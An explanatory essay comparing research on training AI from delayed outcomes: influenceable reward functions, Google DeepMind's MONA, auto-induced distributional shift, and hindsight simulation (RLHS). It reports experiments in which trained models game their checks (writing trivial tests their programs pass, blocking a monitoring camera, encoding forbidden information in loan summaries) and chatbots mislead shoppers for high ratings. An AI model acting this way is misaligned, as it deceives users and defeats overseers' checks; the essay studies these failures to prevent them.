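Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many reports. The last column also assumes that users who reply resemble those who don't. Nearly all the paid participants in the advice trial came back, but ordinary users have less reason to.

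Changes in rare events take even larger samples to detect. If a new wording raises the share of viewers who click from 3% to 3.2%, detecting the change takes about 118,000 views per version. If one viewer in a thousand buys something and purchases rise by the same proportion, it takes about 3.6 million. This is why advertisers train their models on clicks.

Training doesn't need this much certainty about any single answer because it adds up many small adjustments, but each adjustment contains very little information. When d is 0.05, a user who got the better version will report a better result than a user who got the other version only about 51% of the time. Even Cursor, whose feedback is quick and plentiful, describes its signal as noisy and needs large batches to make progress.

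Outcomes measured later can also arrive after the model has been replaced. Cursor wants feedback on the current version of its model, because training on an older version's answers makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. If a company released a new version every five hours and waited three weeks for its users' reports, it would have replaced the model about 100 times before they arrived.

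### When the answer changes the person who grades it

Even if every user reported promptly and accurately, a problem would remain, because an answer can change the standard its reader judges it by. A month after the assistant talked her out of wanting 8K, the shopper gave it a 4.4 and meant it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such cases by giving a person a different scoring function for each "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. If the AI can move someone from one state to another, the developer has to decide which state's scores count.

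In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and scores each exposure at −100. But a single exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further exposures at +100. Suppose the AI exposes him three times, and that leaving him alone would have scored 0:

By Bob's view at each moment: −100 + 100 + 100 = 100

By his view at the start: −100 − 100 − 100 = −300

By his view at the end: 100 + 100 + 100 = 300

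Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a developer might choose. The table gives the best policy under each, assuming Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories and the interaction lasts at least three rounds.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Best policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | Bob's at each moment | Expose him |
| Final | Bob's at the end | Expose him |
| Initial | Bob's at the start | Leave him alone |
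| Natural shifts | Bob's as they would have developed without the AI | Leave him alone |
| Constrained real-time | Bob's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how he develops | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | Bob's now, for the next action only | Leave him alone |
| Privileged | Those of whichever Bob the designer considers right | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | Those of every possible Bob, none of whom may do worse than without the AI | Leave him alone |

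Designers of existing methods already make such choices, usually without meaning to. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time use something close to the real-time objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. A survey taken weeks after the advice is close to the final objective. CollabLLM measures task success against a goal that the researchers wrote down before the conversation, so the model can't raise that part of its reward by changing what the user wants. A live service rarely has a record of what the user wanted before the conversation began.

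Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for the real-time objective. It covers cases where the AI can irreversibly move a person from one of two scoring functions to the other. If the average score per step would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy makes the change. Bob's initial objection is a one-time penalty, and enough later satisfaction outweighs it.

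A defender of the real-time objective could reply that this is the right result, and that if Bob minded more he should have given exposure a lower score. Over 100 rounds, he would have to score the first exposure below −9,900 to outweigh 99 later rounds at +100. But the later Bob could then raise his own scores, the earlier Bob could lower his further, and this could go on forever. Adding their scores makes sense only if a point means the same to both of them, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that.

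The objectives that protect Bob do badly in other cases. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the AI, the initial and myopic objectives both keep him one. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. The initial, natural-shifts and myopic objectives all push him into it because they use the scores he gives before he has tried it. The constrained real-time objective and ParetoUD avoid both outcomes, but mostly by having the AI do nothing.

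Doing nothing also has a downside. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised, she is glad it did. Carroll and colleagues gave her exactly the same scores as Bob, so any objective that uses only the scores must treat the two alike. If it protects Bob from conspiracy theories, it also keeps the trainer from nudging Diana. To treat them differently, the developer has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable, and the scores don't contain that information.

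These are small, invented cases in which the designer knows every score in advance. They also assume that the AI has a neutral way to do nothing, which Carroll and colleagues admit is hard to define in practice. An assistant has no such option when a shopper asks it about 8K, because even refusing to answer may affect what she buys.

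## Stopping later rewards from shaping earlier answers

The myopic objective protected Bob because it counted only the score for the next action, but that also means it doesn't reward useful preparation. An assistant trained this way wouldn't learn to ask the shopper about her budget on Monday so that it could advise her better on Friday, unless she happened to like the question. Google DeepMind's method MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) also counts only the score for the next action, but the rater considers the action's likely later effects when scoring it.

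### What MONA maximises

The two kinds of training adjust each answer towards a higher value of different quantities:

| Training | What it maximises for each answer |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] |
| MONA | r₀ + A₀ |

The instantaneous reward, r₀, is what the answer earns immediately, such as a mark for passing a test. MONA drops the later rewards and adds an approval reward, A₀, which is the rater's estimate of how much the answer improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The rater makes this estimate without seeing how the task turns out. In practice, a single rating can cover both r₀ and A₀.

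In announcing the method, Farquhar and colleagues distinguished two ways training can produce foresight. "Foresight-via-optimization" comes from adding up later rewards, which can reinforce an early move that led to a high total even if nobody understands why it worked. "Foresight-via-reward" comes from rewarding a move because a person expects it to help. An agent with only the second kind can still carry out long plans, but training reinforces a step only if the rater can see the point of it. The rater doesn't have to invent the plan, because the agent can propose something new and explain why it would work.

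For a single rated answer, MONA is nearly the same as RLHF with a careful rater. They differ when one answer sets up the next, as when the AI asks about the shopper's budget. Ordinary training with a long enough horizon credits that question with the ratings of later answers. Under MONA, the question gets credit only if the rater recognises at the time that it will be useful. CollabLLM didn't rely on anyone foreseeing this, because it simulated the rest of the conversation.

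How much performance the agent loses this way depends on the approval. Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA finds the best possible policy if A₀ equals the later reward that the best policy would earn. A rater can't supply that number, but she might estimate the later reward an expert would earn by taking over after this answer. If A₀ exactly equals what the expert would earn, the trained agent earns at least as much as the expert. It can earn more because at each step it chooses the best answer for the expert to continue from.

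Both proofs measure success by the reward the developer wrote down. If a hack earns the most reward, the "best possible policy" is to hack, and approval computed from that policy would teach the agent to hack. The rater's forecast therefore has to be about what she wants to happen, which may differ from what the reward measures.

### Which variables the agent could gain by controlling

Farquhar's group used the test from *Agent Incentives*, which looks for a chain of arrows from a decision, through some variable, to the reward. Number the steps of a task from 1 to T, and let sᵢ be the situation that answer i leads to. Their Theorem 3.1 lists what the agent has a control incentive over when it chooses answer i:

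| Training | Situations | Rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁, …, s_T | rᵢ, rᵢ₊₁, …, r_T |
| MONA | sᵢ only | rᵢ and Aᵢ only |

The proof follows the arrows from the answer to some later reward rⱼ:

answer i → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

In ordinary training, the agent maximises a total that includes rⱼ, so it has an incentive to control everything along the chain. Under MONA, what the agent says on Monday still affects what the shopper believes on Friday. But Friday's rating is not part of Monday's total, so the agent gains nothing on Monday by preparing for it.

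The agent still has a control incentive over Aᵢ, so it can gain by making a bad plan look good to the rater. The theorem also requires that nothing after step i affects Aᵢ. If the rater waits to see the results before she scores the answer, later situations affect her approval, and the agent again has an incentive to control them. In one of the group's experiments, multi-step hacking returned when they computed the approval from simulated continuations of the task.

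Even a forecast can cause this problem if the rater doesn't understand it. Suppose she bases her approval on a prediction market for how much reward the agent will eventually earn. Traders who see that a hack will work will bet on a high reward without having to tell her about the hack. She then approves the first step of a plan she would have rejected had she understood it. Farquhar and colleagues expect that the best approval will often come from a rater who predicts how useful a step will be, given that the agent will continue from there. Requiring her to be able to finish the task herself would be safer, but would restrict the agent more.

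### Writing the tests and then passing them

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small and fast Google language model, did a task in two steps. It first read a description of a programming problem and wrote ten tests, each with an input and the output a correct program should return. It then wrote the program, and its score depended on how many of its own tests the program passed. Another copy of the model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The set-up imitates work that people can check only with help from the system that did it.

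Both kinds of training used exactly the same scores. The score for the tests carried a tenth of the weight of the score for the program. Some invented results illustrate the difference this makes:

| Tests | Weighted score for tests | Score for program | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten varied cases | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| One easy case, repeated ten times | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Ordinary training adjusts the tests using the total, so the model learns to write easy ones. MONA adjusts them using only their own score, which is the same in both rows.

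The researchers trained ten models with each method. After about 500 training steps, the models with ordinary training were hacking heavily. Asked to sort a list, one model wrote the same test ten times, using the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later in training, such programs returned a fixed value. The MONA model's program for the same problem sorted the list. The models with ordinary training scored higher on their own tests, but the MONA models did much better on a separate set of good tests.

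MONA's score gave no credit for varied tests, so the variety probably came from habits the model already had. If a model had begun by writing trivial tests, the score would not have trained it to stop. The researchers had also told the model that it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it much. They think these instructions affected what the model tried during training.

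In a second experiment, on loan applications, ordinary training taught the model to use its first answer to pass on information that it should not have had when giving its second. Training with MONA did not teach it to do this.

Ordinary training doesn't always produce a multi-step hack, even when one is available. In another experiment, two agents bid against each other in repeated auctions. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried to coordinate, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, just as they did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to the complicated training set-up, so the result is only weak evidence that such agents are safe. It does show that the successful experiments used settings where the hack was fairly easy to learn.

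### Two boxes and a camera

Two-step tasks can't test horizons of intermediate length, so Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, a simple game on a four-by-four grid. The agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the game ends when it detects a box going in. Each box pushed into the hole adds 1 to the reward, each step subtracts 0.01, and the game lasts at most 50 steps.

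The agent can earn more by pushing one box into the camera's line of sight and the other into the hole unseen, then pushing in the first box as well. The reward the designers actually wanted subtracts 1 for the second box. With invented numbers of steps, the two strategies compare like this:

| Strategy | Steps | Reward in training | Reward the designers wanted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push in one box | 6 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
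| Block the camera and push in both | 20 | 1.80 | −0.20 |

The researchers produced the approval by calculating how well an agent that behaved as intended would do from each position. They then added random errors to imitate a rater with poor judgement.

With accurate approval, an agent with a one-step horizon pushed in one box and stopped. As the horizon grew, agents became more likely to block the camera. Errors in the approval made short-horizon agents more likely to fail at the task altogether, and a longer horizon helped them succeed. Even when the errors were largest, with a standard deviation of 0.9 (almost the value of a box), some horizons were long enough for the agent to do well and short enough to prevent hacking. But a developer who doesn't know what the hack looks like would find it hard to identify those horizons.

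The researchers also removed the approval. The agent then needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all, but it hacked less than an agent with very inaccurate approval. The short horizon prevents the multi-step hack, and the approval mainly makes the agent competent.

Good approval can also train an agent to stop using a hack. When the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, MONA trained it to push in a single box instead, in about as many training steps as a new agent needed. This approval was lower for moves that led towards the hack, unlike the score for the programming tests.

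### An approver that has to learn

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from an exact calculation of the intended behaviour, which no real rater could make. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this calculation with two simple classifiers trained on examples of play. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to the hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

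| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from results that Farquhar's team released with its code. Heath confirmed the contrast from those data but did not repeat the full training, so these rows are not a second, independent experiment.

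The third row is new, but the agent had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most of Heath's settings had only one run. The agent usually failed at the task, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. With more training, it might learn the intended behaviour or learn to block the camera. The classifiers also had the advantage of learning from examples of the hack, which a rater who has never thought of blocking the camera can't supply.

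Raters' mistakes don't necessarily make an agent useless. When a reader of the MONA announcement raised this worry, Rohin Shah, the senior researcher on the project, replied with the example of booking a restaurant. An inattentive rater might approve of clicking on the menu when the agent should have clicked on the booking page. At the next step she can approve of going back, so the agent wastes a click but can still make the booking. Shah would also let the rater see the immediate result of each click, which he considers safe. This works for mistakes that are easy to notice and reverse, but bad medical advice may be hard to notice and hard to reverse.

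### Horizons between one step and the whole task

A developer who finds a one-step horizon too restrictive can lengthen it. Training then adds up the instantaneous rewards as far as the horizon and uses approval for everything beyond it:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + … as far as the horizon] + approval of what follows

Lowering γ also reduces the influence of later rewards, but only gradually. A fixed horizon can give nearby rewards close to their full weight and gives no weight to rewards beyond it. Rewards beyond the horizon still have an indirect effect, because they shape how training adjusts later answers, and today's reward depends partly on those answers. Farquhar and colleagues think this effect is hard to predict but probably milder than the effect of training on the full total.

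A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable and more likely to hack, but there are exceptions. They give an example with two paths, each three steps long and with no approval reward:

| Path | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Down | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

With a horizon of one, the agent goes up, because 1 is more than −1. With a horizon of two, it goes down, because 9 is more than −9. With three, it goes up again. The one-step agent therefore reaches the reward of 100 by luck. If that reward came from tampering with a camera, the agent would have carried out a three-step hack without any incentive to plan one. Farquhar's group therefore can't prove that a short horizon rules out long hacks, but they argue that training rarely produces one by accident, because plans that look good while doing harm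 are hard to find.

The safe horizon also depends on how complicated the hack is. In a version of Camera Dropbox with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera, depending on the setting. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it started to hack. A developer who doesn't know the easiest hack therefore has to assume that the safe horizon is short.

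The size of a step matters for the same reason. A natural step could be one reply in a conversation or a 50-page business plan delivered as a single answer, and MONA does nothing about tricks inside the plan. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough that people can evaluate it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable damage in it. They admit that nobody knows how small that is for very capable systems.

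### What a short horizon cannot do

MONA doesn't discourage single-step reward hacking, which takes only one answer, like the flattery described earlier. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected output without solving the problem. The researchers removed the incentive to do this by penalising long programs.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) gives newer evidence that one-step training is enough to cause the problem. A reward model scored a chatbot's replies one at a time, and its scores kept rising while performance on a separate test, MindEval, first improved and then declined. Training on whole simulated conversations, with the average score as the reward, produced much the same pattern. The chatbot learned some of the same tricks in both cases, such as asking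 several questions at once, so limiting the horizon would not have removed them.

MONA can also lose good strategies whose value nobody can see in advance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a 37th move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players thought was a blunder until its value became clear later in the game. A rater who had to approve the move in advance would probably have rejected it. In Go, rejecting such a move is a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly and a surprising move that wins is a good move. With advice, a plan that people can't understand but that earns high reward may be brilliant, or it may exploit a mistake in the reward. Farquhar and colleagues are willing to lose the brilliant plans to avoid those that exploit mistakes, at least for systems far more capable than people.

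They didn't recommend MONA for the models of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect reward hacking in those models and change the reward to stop it, and that the possible harm was limited. They made an exception for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it can teach it to avoid being caught, which they compared to breeding resistant bacteria with a weak antibiotic.

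The published evidence still comes from small experiments. Google DeepMind (April 2025) described MONA as research to keep AI systems' long-term planning understandable to humans. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their team was focusing more on getting its work into production, but this general statement is not evidence that Google has trained a product with MONA.

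MONA also has a limit when a model already has goals from earlier learning. MONA removes the reward for planning several steps ahead, but the model might still do so to pursue those goals. It might choose an answer because it expects that answer to commit it to a course it prefers, even though training never rewarded the plan. Farquhar and colleagues consider this concern reasonable and credit it largely to Richard Ngo, who debated myopic training with Shah.

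### Changing the people who rate the next version

Theorem 3.1 covers how training adjusts a single answer. Companies also compare whole versions of a model, keep the better one and train it further. This selection is a second process, and the effects of earlier answers can influence it even though each answer's own horizon is one step.

Suppose a shop tries two versions of its assistant, each with its own customers, and each customer has five conversations. The numbers are invented. Version 1 gets a rating of 3.8 every time. Version 2 persuades customers in the first conversation that independent reviews are worthless. They dislike this and give it 3.6, but afterwards they are easier to please and give it 4.2 in each of the other four. Its average is:

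(3.6 + 4 × 4.2) / 5 = 4.08

The shop keeps version 2. Training may have adjusted each answer only by that answer's own rating, but the comparison rewarded version 2 for changing its customers.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed that selection can have this effect. Their title refers to a system's influence on its own future inputs, such as the people who will use it next. In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

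| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent 0.5 more now, whatever it did last time, but cooperating raises its next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round, while one that always defects gets −0.5. An agent with a one-step horizon should still defect. Cooperating counts as failure in this test because it means giving up reward now to change the conditions for later rewards.

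Agents with ordinary one-step training almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, though the reward and the learners' one-step horizon were unchanged. Cooperators tended to score higher at selection because they were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

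Later rewards can shape an agent's behavior even without selection. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, again with a one-step horizon. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. It tended to repeat its moves, so it mostly cooperated after having cooperated, when the reward was 0, and mostly defected after having defected, when the reward was −0.5. On average, cooperation therefore looked about as good as defection, even though defecting would have earned a higher reward in any particular round.

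The same confusion could arise when a company trains on live ratings. If an assistant gives people the same kind of answer every week, most ratings for that kind of answer come from people whom earlier answers have already influenced. Although a live service usually shows a person only one answer, comparing several answers to the same message from her would avoid this, because her earlier experience is the same for all of them.

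Krueger's group also simulated a news service in which a recommender tried to predict which article each user would click. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users shifted faster towards the types who kept returning. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training was associated with larger changes in users only above about 60% accuracy. The problem might therefore not show up in a weak system.

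These systems were very small, and in the news simulation the researchers built in the influence on users. The results show that selection can reward such influence, but not how often it does so in chatbots that people use.

Their proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection, although it still reached 20% in some small populations. The shop could similarly assign each conversation to a version at random. Both versions would then meet the same mix of customers, so version 2 would still bear the loss from turning people against reviews but would share the benefit with the other version. In the news simulation, however, context swapping did not work well.

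## Showing raters simulated consequences before they rate

MONA's rater has to judge an answer before she can see what it leads to, so a persuasive answer can distort her forecast. In Liang and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates what the user does after the conversation and how it turns out. The rater sees this simulated outcome before scoring the conversation, so she doesn't have to forecast it. Nobody has to wait for a real outcome, and no real user has to make a bad purchase.

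### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang's group define two ways to estimate a user's utility, which depends on what happens after the conversation:

foresight value = E[utility], using the user's beliefs about the world

hindsight value = E[utility], using a simulator's beliefs about the world

The user's beliefs depend on what the AI has just told her, but a developer can keep the conversation from influencing the simulator's predictions by leaving it out of the simulator's prompt.

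Suppose buying television A is worth 1 to a shopper if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. She first thinks there is a 30% chance that it does, so buying it has a foresight value of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The assistant then claims that A has 8K, which raises her estimate to 90% and the foresight value to 0.8. A simulator that isn't shown the claim, and also assigns a 30% chance, still gives the purchase a hindsight value of −0.4. If it were shown the conversation, it might accept the claim and describe the shopper enjoying her 8K picture.

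The simulator in this example is wrong, since A has no chance of having 8K, but the assistant can't make that error larger by lying. In the version they published in July 2026, Liang and colleagues therefore argue that hindsight helps even if the AI's own model of the world supplies the outcomes.

This argument covers the result of each purchase but not the choice of what to buy. If the simulator put the chance of 8K at 60%, buying A would appear to be worth 0.2, more than the 0 for buying nothing. The assistant would then gain by talking the shopper into buying A. So a simulator's fixed errors can still teach an assistant to steer people towards whatever the simulator overrates.

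The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang's group proved that if a rater sees the results of N further steps, her estimate of the difference between two assistants is wrong by at most:

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward per step − lowest reward per step) / (1 − γ)

If a step is a month, rewards vary by one point and γ is 0.9, this limit is 9 points with no hindsight, about 2.5 with a year of hindsight and 0.2 with three years. The proof assumes that the rater's preferences stay the same and that she sees what really happens, but a three-year simulation would accumulate the simulator's mistakes over all three years.

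### Training in simulated shops

Liang's group tested the method on chatbots that advised customers about products, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation the customer chose among three options, each with a price and eight features that could be present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot could see the full list of features, but the customer had to ask about them. Each customer had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and some also wanted the lowest price.

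Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model from Meta, simulated both the customer and the results. The customer talked to the chatbots in two shops and picked the service it found more satisfactory. It picked right after the conversations for ordinary RLHF, but for RLHS it first decided what to buy and learned whether the purchase met its requirement. Even the "RLHF" models were therefore trained on a simulated customer's preferences rather than people's. Each task supplied 10,000 of these comparisons to train the chatbots, which were much smaller Llama models.

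The researchers measured utility separately from the ratings:

- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the purchase didn't meet the requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid

In one example, two televisions had 8K resolution, one priced at $1,860 and the other at $1,438. Buying the cheaper one scored 1, and buying the more expensive one scored 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77.

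These are the results for Llama-2-7B in the product shop, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1:

| Training | Customer's rating | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight ratings, 70B simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight ratings, chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement, yet they were almost perfectly satisfied at the time. Hindsight made the average positive. The smaller simulator was less accurate but kept most of the benefit, which supports the claim that a flawed simulator is good enough, at least for questions as simple as whether a television has 8K resolution.

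The harm from immediate ratings also depended on the training method. Utility fell to −0.51 when the chatbot learned only from a fixed set of comparisons, and to −0.71 when it kept generating new answers and learned from a reward model's scores for them.

The effects extended beyond shopping. Liang's group trained a Llama-3-8B model only on the product shop, then gave it standard tests of truthfulness. On one set of tests for made-up facts, its average score was 0.50 after hindsight training, compared with 0.44 before any of this training and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

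### What people thought once they knew the result

Liang's group then recruited 200 people online and gave each of them one shopping task. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants received a product requirement, asked about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product, and the study used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

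| Measure | RLHF | RLHS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who had only the first ratings could not have told the two chatbots apart. Those ratings correlated significantly with utility among people who used the RLHS chatbot but not among those who used the RLHF chatbot, so honest answers also made immediate ratings more informative.

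The experiment is good evidence that real people are misled by the claims that training on immediate ratings produced. It is weaker evidence about long-term satisfaction, because the median participant finished in just under five minutes, nobody actually received a television, and the "later" rating came moments after the first. The chatbots' replies were also written in advance, so participants couldn't question a doubtful claim.

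The instructions fixed what participants needed, and the simulated customers' needs were fixed in the same way, so neither group could change its mind. An assistant that tried to persuade a shopper that 8K isn't worth having would have had little chance of succeeding, and neither experiment shows whether hindsight training would encourage this kind of persuasion.

The training also used a language model to stand in for customers. To check the model, Liang's group had 30 people judge each of ten pairs of shops. The 70B model agreed with the majority in all ten cases, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But with only ten cases, a model that agreed with the majority 90% of the time would still get all ten right about a third of the time.

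Individual tastes are harder to simulate. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a language model saw some of a buyer's earlier choices and predicted which of two descriptions that buyer would prefer. It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the paper concludes that this is too inaccurate to replace human evaluation. The two results are compatible because most people agree that a shop shouldn't lie about a feature they asked for, but differ in which descriptions they like.

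Hindsight also failed in one of the examples Liang's group published. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight named A as the only suitable option. The customer bought it, and it did have adjustable racks, so the result didn't show her that B would have saved $180. The researchers call this "partial hindsight" because the customer learns only about the product she bought. They also tried "oracle hindsight", which gives her the full information, but real buyers seldom find out what the other products would have been like.

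### Letting a frozen model finish the task

Farquhar and colleagues found that looking ahead made training worse in the loan task, in which a model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The applicant's nationality was not supposed to affect the decision. With MONA, another model rated the summary without seeing the outcome, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect the trained model's decisions.

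The researchers then replaced that rating with the result of a rollout, in which the rest of the task is played out from a given point. A frozen model, which training no longer changes, read the summary and made the loan decision. The reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The approval no longer depended on the agent's own later actions, so the agent had no incentive to coordinate with them. But the undesired behaviour returned, even though the optimisation horizon was still one step. The agent learned to word its summaries so that the frozen model's decisions depended on nationality.

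Farquhar's group concluded that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its consequences. Applying this to RLHS, they argued that the method addresses flattery, a single-step hack, but risks encouraging multi-step hacks. For future systems far more capable than people, they think it would be safer to keep relying on the rater's forecast and address flattery in other ways, such as giving raters better help.

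### From the rater's own forecast to full outcome reward

A developer has many options between a pure forecast and a measured outcome. Farquhar's group describe six, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. For each, the right-hand column lists what an answer can influence to raise its reward, in addition to everything in the rows above.

| How the rater arrives at her approval | What the answer can now gain from influencing |
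| --- | --- |
| She forecasts how she would finish the task herself | Her impression of the answer |
| She forecasts how useful the answer will be if the agent carries on | Her expectations of the agent's later steps |
| She relies on a prediction market or a research team | The forecasts of people who know more than she does |
| She finishes the task herself, in a simulator or for real, and uses the reward she gets | Her later actions |
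| She has the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent's own later actions, and whatever the simulator includes |
| She has the agent finish the task in the real world | Everything that affects the real reward |

If the shop's chatbot turns a customer against independent reviews on Monday so that she will believe its exaggerations on Friday, would raters approve of Monday's answer?

If the rater imagines advising the customer herself from Tuesday onwards, she plans to give honest advice, and a customer who ignores reviews doesn't help her do that.

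If she instead imagines the chatbot carrying on, she can approve of steps towards advice that is better than her own. MONA's experiments with language models used this kind of approval. But the chatbot might give a plausible reason for Monday's answer, such as that many reviews are fake, and she might accept it. This is a single-step hack, because it misleads her about the answer she is rating.

If the rater relies on a prediction market, Monday's answer can earn her approval even if the plan would appall her, because traders who foresee a high rating on Friday don't have to tell her why they expect it. Farquhar's group call this a principal-agent problem, in which the people she relies on have different aims from hers. The same could happen with a research team if she asked it only how much reward to expect. She could have the market pay out on something she cares about more than the rating,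 such as whether the customer got a suitable product, but then she would need a trustworthy way to measure it.

When the rater finishes the task herself and rates the chatbot's answer by the reward she gets, the chatbot can gain by influencing what she does. Suppose Monday's answer comes with notes for whoever advises the customer next, and the notes recommend an exaggerated sales pitch. If she uses the pitch on Friday without realising that it misleads, she gets a high rating, and Monday's answer gets the credit. A hack she would be very unlikely to carry out by accident still earns nothing. The loan experiment is an example of this stage, with the frozen model in place of the rater.

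If the chatbot finishes the task in a simulator, it can do the exaggerating itself. The remaining protection comes from whatever the simulator leaves out. For example, if simulated customers never look at reviews, the chatbot gains nothing by turning them against reviews. Once real customers replace the simulated ones, the rater repeats the calculation that ordinary reinforcement learning would do, and MONA no longer helps.

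Farquhar's group expect the agent's reward to rise and safety to fall along this range, but they didn't test all of it. Heath's small study of learned approval was a start, but its agents mostly failed at the task.

RLHS doesn't fit exactly into any of the six, because the user acts on the answer, and the user is neither the overseer nor the agent. It is closest to the stage at which the rater finishes the task herself, because someone other than the agent acts and the rating depends on the result. That stage is fairly risky in Farquhar's ordering, so the two groups disagree about better simulators. Liang's group expect the method to improve as AI models get better at predicting the world, even if those models aren't aligned with human aims. Farquhar's group point out that an agent finishing its task in a perfect simulator has much the same incentives as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

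### Why the two results differ

Nobody has tried both methods on the same task, so for now any explanation has to come from comparing their designs. They differ most in what the outcome measured. In the shop, a customer learned whether the television had 8K, which was what she and the researchers wanted to know. In the loan task, the researchers deliberately used a wrong outcome measure. The supposedly correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but it matched their finances only 70% of the time. A decision earned 1 if it was counted as correct and −1 if it wasn't, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that used it could average 1.

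Each group tested a case in which the other group's preferred signal was the faulty one. In the shop, ratings given straight after the conversation rewarded lies, and the outcome exposed them. In the loan task, the outcome rewarded the use of nationality, while the rating given without the outcome did not. The dishwasher example in the RLHS study also supports this explanation. The outcome measure there left out the cheaper model, and the chatbot's answer exploited that omission. But this is a single published example, and Liang's group don't report how often it happened.

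The difference in who acted on the answer, a simulated customer in one study and the frozen model in the other, matters less than it might seem. In both studies, the answer influenced a decision but couldn't change the facts that determined the result, because the television's resolution and the correct loan decision were settled in advance. The loan experiment therefore already had the main safeguard of RLHS, an outcome that the AI's words can't distort, but the safeguard didn't help.

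The two cases still differ in what happened after the decision. The customer learned whether the product met her requirement and then gave a rating. The frozen model had nothing at stake, and the reward was used directly in training without anyone judging the decision. A person reviewing the decisions might have objected to the use of nationality, but she would have had to compare similar applicants of different nationalities to notice it, because a single decision wouldn't reveal it.

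The number of steps doesn't explain much either, although Farquhar's group base their reply to RLHS on it. The loan task had two steps, but in the rollout version a single summary was enough to sway a reader that never changed, much as a single sales pitch sways a shopper.

Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. They gave a frozen model summaries written by an agent with ordinary training and had it make the decisions. Early in training, the frozen model earned almost as much reward as the agent, so the agent had learned to sway a reader without relying on its own second step. The agent did clearly better with its own summaries only later, which suggests that its two steps had begun to work together. The frozen-model result therefore shows that a flawed outcome can corrupt training through one answer, but it is weak evidence about hacks that need several answers.

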